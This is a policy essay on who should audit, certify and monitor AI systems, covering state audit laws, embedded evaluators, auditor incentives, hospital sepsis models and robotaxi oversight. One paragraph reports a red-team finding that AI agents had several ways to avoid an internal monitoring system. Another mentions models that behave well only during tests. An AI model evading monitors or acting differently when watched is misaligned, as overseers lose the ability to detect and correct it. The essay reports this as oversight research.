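Buyers could make such certificates almost compulsory without a new law. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customer data, which spread because large customers insisted on it. They want AI certificates to have several tiers, with the higher ones reserved for systems with evidence of real benefit. That would reward companies for running trials, but a benefit shown in one place may not appear in another.

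### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested whether AI tutors help students learn. The results ranged from a large gain to a substantial loss.

| Setting | How students used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schools in Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy with an AI tutor, which students seldom used | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
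| A US university, 30 instructors | Access to an AI tutor as part of a course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) equates the gain there to more than a year of typical progress and reports that stronger students gained most. Google DeepMind was testing its own company's product, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report the Tennessee trial in *One Click Away*, and Liu and colleagues (2026) report the university trial in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*.

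The trials involved different products, ages and measures of success, so they cannot be used to rank the tutors. But they do show why a certificate calling an AI tutor "effective" would be close to meaningless. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions. In Tennessee, students had access to the tutor but mostly ignored it, and a better model would not have helped those who never opened it. A useful certificate would state the subject, the age group, the teacher's role and how much students used the tutor. A school planning to use it under different conditions would need its own trial. A tutor can also raise average scores while widening the gap between students, if stronger students gain most.

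### Which version did the testers use?

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, seven chatbots answered questions about voting as part of a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that in October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

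Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the interface for software developers instead of the website that voters would use. The objection is fair in principle, since a product can include instructions, filters and search tools that the model alone lacks. But the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. If so, the missing safeguards would explain little of Claude's error rate. Publishing the questions, answers and separate results for each interface would let outsiders check this.

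The website results are the right evidence for a voter using Claude directly. But a company could use the developer interface to build its own voting assistant, and its customers would then depend on whatever safeguards the company had added. The developer results are a better warning for that company. Results can also go out of date. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections, so the October figure may no longer have described the product voters were using by the time they read it.

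## Who should do the verifying, and who should pay for it?

Few people have inside access to an AI model and are also free to publish what they find. The nonprofit that tested the election chatbots could ask them anything and publish the answers, but it had only a customer's access to the models. The developers' engineers could have checked which safeguards were active, but they would have needed their employers' permission to publish the results.

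The table compares five arrangements as they stood in late 2026. Some of the entries are judgements.

| Who checks | Competence | Access | Independence | Power to publish | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Highest | Everything | None | What the employer allows | Large |
| Auditors the developer hires | Good on procedures, uneven on models | What the law or contract gives | Developer chooses and pays them | Developer publishes a redacted copy | A very young market |
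| Evaluators embedded in the company | Strong on models | Close to an employee's | Developer invites them | Their own reports, with some redactions | A few small organisations |
| State-designated verifiers | The state assesses it | What the client agrees to | State can drop them, but the client pays | Methods every year; no duty to publish findings | None designated yet |
| Government examiners | Hard to recruit | What the law lets them demand | No client, but political pressure | Set by law | Possibly hundreds of staff |

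The developer's own staff will do most of the testing whatever the law requires, because they work with a model throughout its training. But they may not pass on bad news, just as Boeing did not pass on its test pilot's "catastrophic" simulator result.

### Europe's two routes

The EU's AI Act relies on developers to check themselves more than its strict reputation suggests. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale, by one of two routes. Under "internal control", the developer compares its quality system and technical documents with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Under the other, a notified body examines the quality system and documents before the developer signs.

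| System | Route | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring | Self-assessment | December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition at a distance | Self-assessment allowed if the developer follows the EU's official standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | The product law's own procedure, often with a notified body | August 2028 |

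No outsider has to examine software that rejects job applicants before a company sells it. There is a practical case for this, since a regulator can look for bias in hiring statistics later, and there are too few qualified examiners to review every product. But a rejected applicant may never find out that the software was at fault, so complaints are a poor substitute for an examination before sale.

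Developers of biometric systems can choose their route only if the relevant standards exist, and Europe's standards bodies have been slow to finish them. That delay was one reason the EU postponed these duties. Without the standards, a developer has to use a notified body, which it will normally choose and pay itself, as the breast implant maker PIP did. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority does the notified body's job instead.

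Neither route applies to general-purpose models. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate those itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois is the first American state to require third-party audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The governor signed it in July 2026.

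The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers above the state's compute and revenue thresholds to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10, which covers their safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety.

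A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. These rules prevent the crudest abuses, such as a bonus for a clean report, but they still let the developer choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and hire a different one the next year. Section 10 doesn't require companies to change auditors periodically and leaves open whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

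The access rules are stronger. The auditor must get everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable protection for trade secrets, but an auditor who isn't allowed to keep notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later.

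The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to conclude that any model is safe, or that the risk thresholds the developer set for itself are strict enough. The required audit doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in a different section.

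No state body has an explicit right to the full report. The developer receives it first and must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either of them asks for the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law.

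A later section exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" those two bodies from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought the two bodies might receive full copies. The attorney general might obtain one through an investigation, but investigators need a reason to start, and that reason could be in the redacted part. Illinois could fix this by letting a few officials read the full report at the developer's offices, under the same restrictions the auditor accepts.

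Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company with revenue above $500 million, publicity may matter more than the fine. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires. Section 10 sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the public may wait until well into 2028 or later for the first results.

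### California: approved verifiers and no duty to use them

California has done nearly the reverse. SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, sets up a way for the state to recognise good auditors but does not require any company to hire one. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organisation (IVO) and how it can lose that status.

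The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, which the committee considered on 1 July.

| | July version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A new commission of seven members | An existing state agency, advised by working groups |
| Standards for AI systems | A minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for safety | None; auditors propose their own metrics and methods when they apply |
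| What an IVO is expert in | Judging whether a system goes well beyond the minimum | Assessing risks and choosing how to measure them |
| Payment | A general duty to manage conflicts of interest | Fees at "reasonable market rates" that do not depend on the result |
| Duty to hire an IVO | None | None, and the law states this expressly |

The biggest loss from the July version was its standards. A public body would have decided what a safe system had to achieve, and auditors would have applied its decision. The enacted law instead has the agency assess the auditors, each of which brings its own way of measuring risk. Two auditors could therefore test the same product differently and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule.

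But the critics of the July version had a point. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could write standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field, when established standards bodies use thousands of experts. TechNet, another trade group, feared that companies would face conflicting definitions of good practice, because Ohio was considering its own IVO scheme and Connecticut was considering a pilot. A better compromise would have been to start with one or two uses, such as medical agents, and adopt existing standards where they were good enough.

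The fee rule resembles the one in Illinois but adds the phrase "reasonable market rates", which currently gives the agency little guidance. In a letter the committee quotes, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", and a market with hardly any sales has no reliable going rate. Under the law, the agency also considers whether an IVO depends on the company it assesses for its operations or management. A small IVO that gets most of its income from one developer could formally meet that condition and still be very reluctant to lose the client.

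Companies might hire an IVO anyway, to help their reputation or protect themselves in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's criteria counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Developers therefore have a reason to seek an audit and to want it to be favourable. The public might learn little from these audits, because IVOs must report their methods and funding to the state every year, but not their findings.

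A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces its text. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI. Registered auditors may not assess their own work or look for a job with the client during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who had a major role in the audited work as the client's employee in the past 12 months. They must describe what they were unable to examine and keep their evidence for ten years. The duty to keep evidence could conflict with the Illinois law if one audit served both states, because Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor to keep materials.

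An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law applies the ban only during the audit, so auditors who hope to join the developer soon afterwards have a reason to be lenient.

Auditors have to describe their methods and qualifications to register, but the agency does not examine these first, so registration is not accreditation. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. The register will therefore help people trace bad auditors more than it helps them find good ones.

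According to the committee, an early version of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators removed that requirement. California will therefore check auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Illinois will require audits but has no state check on the auditors, so each state has roughly half of a workable system.

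### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for auditors sooner than either state, but only as a voluntary commitment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

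The accord had no dates until December, when the government's AI task force agreed them with the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

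The deadline for hiring auditors oddly falls a month before the one for minimum standards, which the companies themselves will write. An auditor can use that month to learn how the company works, but it can't test compliance with standards that don't exist yet. There is also no deadline for finishing the audits. The deadlines could still help, because a company that has already hired an auditor and set aside a budget will find it easier to comply with Illinois law a year later.

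### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have gone further by letting outside researchers work among their staff. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

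OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A request is weaker than a veto, but a delay matters if the company can release the model before the assessment is published. A fairer rule would require the company to announce any delay it requests and how long it would last.

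Deep access can reveal things that a review of documents would miss. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch the AI agents working inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. An auditor who only confirmed that OpenAI had a monitoring policy could have missed these problems. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

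That test took place under a separate, short arrangement, so it is better evidence for giving verifiers deep access than for stationing them on site permanently. Long stays carry a known risk, because people find it harder to criticise colleagues they know well. American bank regulators rotate their senior examiners partly for that reason.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes METR's position sound more secure than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. But METR is freer to publish its findings than bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential.

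Very few people can do this work. METR now has staff or agreements at two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR made a serious mistake or lost its funding, outside scrutiny of both companies would suffer at once. Nobody has shown that this arrangement could extend to dozens of developers, let alone to every company that builds a medical agent.

### Gujarat's auditors

Banning fees that depend on the result leaves a subtler incentive in place, because an auditor may lose a client by writing an honest report. Suppose an unfavourable report adds a probability q of losing a client whose future fees are worth V. A false report has a probability r of exposure, which would cost the auditor L in penalties and lost business. If money is all that matters, honesty pays only when

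qV < rL

In an invented example, an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five more years, so the future business (V) is worth $10 million. If an unfavorable report adds a 30% chance of losing the client (q), honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. If false reports have a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million to outweigh that loss. A regulator can strengthen the incentive to report honestly by raising the penalty, making exposure more likely, or taking the choice of auditor away from the client so that q falls to zero.

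The best evidence on whether this works comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to pay for a yearly environmental audit there, and each plant chose its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the others they changed four things:

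- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- A separate technical team went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful at the plants where the new rules applied, so the difference came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

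Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so its results don't separate the effect of the central pool from the effects of random assignment and repeat measurements. A government that copied only the pool might see less improvement, because it would reduce the auditor's dependence on the client without raising the low chance of exposure.

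### How much of this would work for AI?

The pool would be the easiest part to copy. Frontier developers are few and rich, so a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise at least $500,000 a year from every company above the Illinois threshold, and $20 million from one with revenue of $20 billion. The idea has some support in the industry. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, quoted by the California committee, suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. It would also leave evaluators generally free to publish, including about how the developer treated them, as long as they protected confidential information.

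Random assignment would be harder. The auditors in Gujarat could all measure smoke from a chimney, but AI evaluators specialise. One that is good at looking for hidden objectives inside a model may know little about biological weapons. Developers would also object to giving access to an outsider who might soon work for a competitor. A regulator could instead approve a short list for each kind of audit, give the people on it security clearance in advance, and choose one at random. The developer could object only on the grounds of a specific conflict of interest.

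Repeating an AI audit is harder than repeating a pollution audit. A second team in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but an AI audit often ends in a judgement on which two honest auditors might disagree, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The second team should therefore check whether the company ran a test, what the score was and whether an incident is missing from the records, since honest auditors should agree on those facts. The developer would have to preserve the tested version of the model, because an update could make the repeat meaningless.

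Because there are few developers, a state could afford to repeat part of every audit, if it had ten to audit, say, instead of picking a random few. With the invented numbers above, raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 50% would reduce the necessary penalty from $30 million to $6 million.

The reduction in pollution in Gujarat depended on a regulator that read the reports and punished the worst cases. The Illinois attorney general will receive redacted reports, and nobody in the state is required to repeat any of the auditors' work. Truthful auditors would still help investors and customers, but they could influence developers much less than they influenced polluters in Gujarat.

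### Who checks the auditors?

Nearly everyone agrees that auditors need some oversight, but people disagree about who should qualify as an auditor, and many of them have a commercial interest in the answer.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises the White House accord for requiring independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". As the article discloses, Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

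Other auditing firms have taken similar positions. BABL AI supported AB 1405, and its chief executive testified for the bill. Eticas supported SB 813. A register can give established firms official standing and deter casual competitors. This commercial interest is a good reason to be wary when a firm recommends a qualification it already holds, but it doesn't make Desai wrong about the accord, since anyone who reads it can see whether the definitions are there.

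The trade groups that wrote to California's legislators also wanted certified professionals who would face legal consequences for misconduct. They cited the lack of such people in opposing AB 1405, a bill to regulate auditors. Two of the groups then opposed SB 813, though one said it would drop its opposition if legislators amended the bill. Their detailed objections may have been fair, but a company that opposes audits because there are no qualified auditors, and also opposes each plan for qualifying them, will never have to be audited.

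Under AB 1405, a licensed accountant who follows the profession's rules automatically satisfies the law's requirements on independence and on the contents of reports. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board. These provisions avoid duplicating rules for a profession that already has strict ones. But experience testing a company's financial controls does little to prepare someone to find a model that behaves well only during tests. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. A frontier audit therefore needs a team with both, and a qualification designed for only one would exclude people the team needs.

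Financial auditing also provides a model for supervising AI auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. It inspects the largest audit firms every year, and public companies fund it through a compulsory fee. The board increases the chance of exposing a bad audit, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the auditors still have a reason to go easy on them. A similar board would be a reasonable minimum for AI.

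Such supervision need not be expensive by the industry's standards. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the register. That is a lot to spend on maintaining a list, and the state would get more for the same money by inspecting a sample of audits.

### What government should examine itself

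Based on a comparison of nine auditing regimes, Stein and colleagues recommend a direct public role in the most safety-critical tests. They divide the work by how much of the model the examiner has to see. They would leave "black-box" tests, which need only the model's answers, largely to private auditors, along with audits of a company's management and security. The public role matters most in "grey-box" and "white-box" tests, which need access to some or all of the model's internal workings.

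They also conclude that public bodies would need extensive access to models and facilities, and that staffing should grow with the industry's risk, size and concentration. Drawing on nuclear safety and the life sciences, they estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff. A draft federal bill would rely more on private firms, which the government would license to audit frontier developers twice a year.

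The outsiders with the deepest known access are now mostly from private nonprofits, which is almost the opposite of what Stein and colleagues recommend. This makes sense as an emergency measure, since METR, unlike a new agency, can start next week. It would be a poor permanent arrangement for the gravest risks, because a developer that disliked the findings could choose not to invite the evaluators back. Governments should use the next few years to hire people who can work alongside the embedded evaluators and eventually repeat their tests under a legal right of access.

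Private evaluators should stay even then. Public examiners have no client to please, but they answer to ministers or a president. The White House has forced models offline this year without telling the public what was wrong with them. An evaluator with the right to publish could say whether the evidence justified such an order, and could object if the government ignored evidence of danger for political reasons.

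Most AI products will never get this much attention. The hospital's medication agent could fall outside the Illinois audit if its developer is small and rents its model from another company. But SB 813 covers any AI system, and customers are free to ask for an IVO's report. A single hospital has little bargaining power and might get whichever report the seller had already bought. Fifty hospitals could agree on a standard for medication agents, choose the verifier themselves and share the cost. The developer would still have to open its records, but the verifier would depend on the hospitals for future work.

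## Who should watch a system in use and approve its changes?

An update can make an approval out of date, and so can a change at the hospital, such as opening a cancer ward, switching laboratories or hiring doctors who trust the software more than their predecessors did.

### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

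*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of those cases. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of those flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group an alarm could help most.

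Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The Michigan study found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model could therefore score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The two sides had measured different things, and Michigan's measure was closer to what a ward needs. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not accuse Epic of a calculation error.

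Epic had started work on a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the study came out. It released the new version in 2022 with a definition of sepsis that matched the international consensus, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). Hospitals can train this version on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems and found that it beat the old version at all four. But each health system needed a different alert setting to catch the same share of cases.

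| Health system | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Michigan would miss more cases with Emory's setting, and Emory's staff would get more false alarms with Michigan's, so Epic cannot choose one correct setting for the whole country. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools, not only the one for sepsis, did worse in hospitals than the company had reported, with large differences between sites.

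A better version doesn't help hospitals that keep using the old one. In August 2025, three years after the new model's release, 95 healthcare organisations used it and more than 100 still used the original.

### The operator's jobs, in order

The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system, keep its logs and stop using it if it appears dangerous. Most of these duties make sense for any hospital, even where the law doesn't require them.

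The first job is to check the system on local cases before staff rely on it. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, did this with Epic's new sepsis model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group trained the model on its own records and then ran it for over five months without showing anyone the scores. Across 198,494 visits the AUC was 0.89. But in about two-thirds of those visits the emergency department sent the patient home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75, which is the figure a hospital needs if it is buying an alarm for its wards.

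The second job is training staff to understand the system's output, which is easy to misread. For example, a score of 60 from the sepsis model does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Staff also need to know what to do when they disagree with the system and which patients the developer left out of its tests.

How well supervision works depends mostly on how the hospital designs the supervisor's job. The operator should also log each case and the version of the system that handled it. The EU requires operators to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate an overdose but may be too short for harm that builds up slowly, such as the effects of years on an outdated prescription.

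When something goes wrong, the operator has to tell the developer and often a regulator. If a medical device may have caused a death, an American hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If the device may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer within the same period. Reporting works only if somebody connects the harm to the device. A nurse who sees a patient bleeding may reasonably blame the blood thinner without suspecting the software that set the dose.

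The last job is switching the system off. The hospital should name someone who can do this at any hour, and should practise working without it. If the hospital cut its pharmacy staff after buying the medication agent, switching the agent off could be dangerous too.

### Which hospitals can do this?

A US government survey suggests that most hospitals do some of this work. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The table covers only the hospitals that used it.

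| Check | For at least some models | For all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% |

These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals check their models. About half of the hospitals replied, and those that did were reporting on themselves. A "yes" might mean a trial like the one in Massachusetts or a quick look at a few charts. Another 18% did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch. But the share that checked all or most models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year.

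Some hospitals are better able to test their models than others. Chang and colleagues found that larger, urban and system-owned hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models locally. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that an earlier study found more testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own tools. Hospitals that buy a model test less often, even though they have more reason to test because they know less about how the model works.

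Generative AI may widen the gap. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that hospitals with the strongest evaluation practices tended to adopt it more cautiously. Some early adopters may therefore be the least able to notice the AI's mistakes.

Some small hospitals have nobody to test an AI system, so simply ordering every hospital to test would produce a lot of paperwork from them. A shared team could instead run each hospital's test on that hospital's own records, with the developer paying and the hospitals in control. A hospital that cannot arrange even this should not let an AI system change doses.

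Some large hospitals build models as well as use them. Such a hospital would have no trouble getting information about its own models, but it would still need an outsider to check its work. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

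### Recalls of AI devices

Two studies measured how often companies recalled AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 devices had 182 recalls between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that used the 510(k) route. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices, a median of 458 days after approval.

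Both studies link recalls to missing clinical evidence, but the link is weaker than it first appears. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. For one typical device, an imaging system that combines software and hardware, the researchers estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. Many of the recalls may also have had little to do with AI, since companies recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2% of software-only devices.

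Ren and colleagues' finding about use is more relevant to operators. They found reports of problems with how people used a device, or failed to use it as the manufacturer expected, for 31 devices, and companies recalled 12 of these devices. A laboratory test of a model cannot reveal such problems, because they involve the staff as well as the software.

A low recall rate does not prove that a device is safe, because a company can recall a product only after someone notices a fault. A badly monitored device might well have fewer recalls than a closely watched one. Lee and colleagues also could not count faults that developers corrected in ordinary software updates.

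### When a human supervisor helps

A supervisor can prevent harm if they have enough time, information and skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to stop it. The pharmacist would need ten hours to check all 300 changes before the morning round, at two minutes each. The pharmacist's signature will mainly provide someone to blame unless the hospital hires more pharmacists or requires approval only for large increases and high-risk drugs.

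To measure whether its supervisors help, a hospital can hide known errors among the orders and count how many they catch. It should do this on an ordinary busy morning, since a pharmacist who catches 18 out of 20 in a quiet trial might catch only eight on the ward. The hidden errors must never reach a patient, so the test needs a second check after the pharmacist's.

The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how responsibility for an accident can fall on the person supervising the system. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Uber had reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking when Uber's software was driving. The NTSB blamed the driver's distraction but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure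 to guard against complacency. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, but Uber designed the job and could have made it safer.

### Remote staff and licensed operators

Robotaxis have no driver, but people in a control room help them when they get stuck. Usually these people answer a question, such as whether the car may go around a parked lorry, and the car continues to steer itself. In 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, said that its cars received such help 2–4% of the time and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

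Suppose one assistant looks after 20 cars and each needs help 3% of the time. The assistant is then busy about 60% of the time, which is manageable. If every car starts needing help 10% of the time, together they need twice as much help as the assistant can give. Waymo, another robotaxi company, had this problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Its cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops, but some first requested confirmation from staff. These requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A regulator should therefore ask how many staff are available in an emergency that affects the whole fleet, because this is hard to judge from the average workload.

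Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the licensed operator of a car with "no user in charge" must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The same company may also be responsible for how the car drives. This improves on what happened in Tempe mainly because the duty falls on the company that sets the staffing levels, and the government can suspend its licence. The government has not yet written the detailed licensing rules, so nobody knows how many cars one person will be allowed to look after.

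Remote staff can do little if the car doesn't detect a situation that requires their help. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars failed to do so while a woman was trapped underneath it.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

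Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days later. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV, but those who attended did not mention it. They had planned to rely on the video to show it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. It later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

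The DMV could not ask about an event it didn't know had happened. For any crash with an injury, the law should require the company to preserve all video and vehicle data from shortly before the first impact until emergency crews release the car. The company should send the regulator a copy before editing or summarising the data. Companies can reasonably ask regulators to protect trade secrets and the privacy of people in the video, and regulators can do so without letting the company choose where the recording ends.

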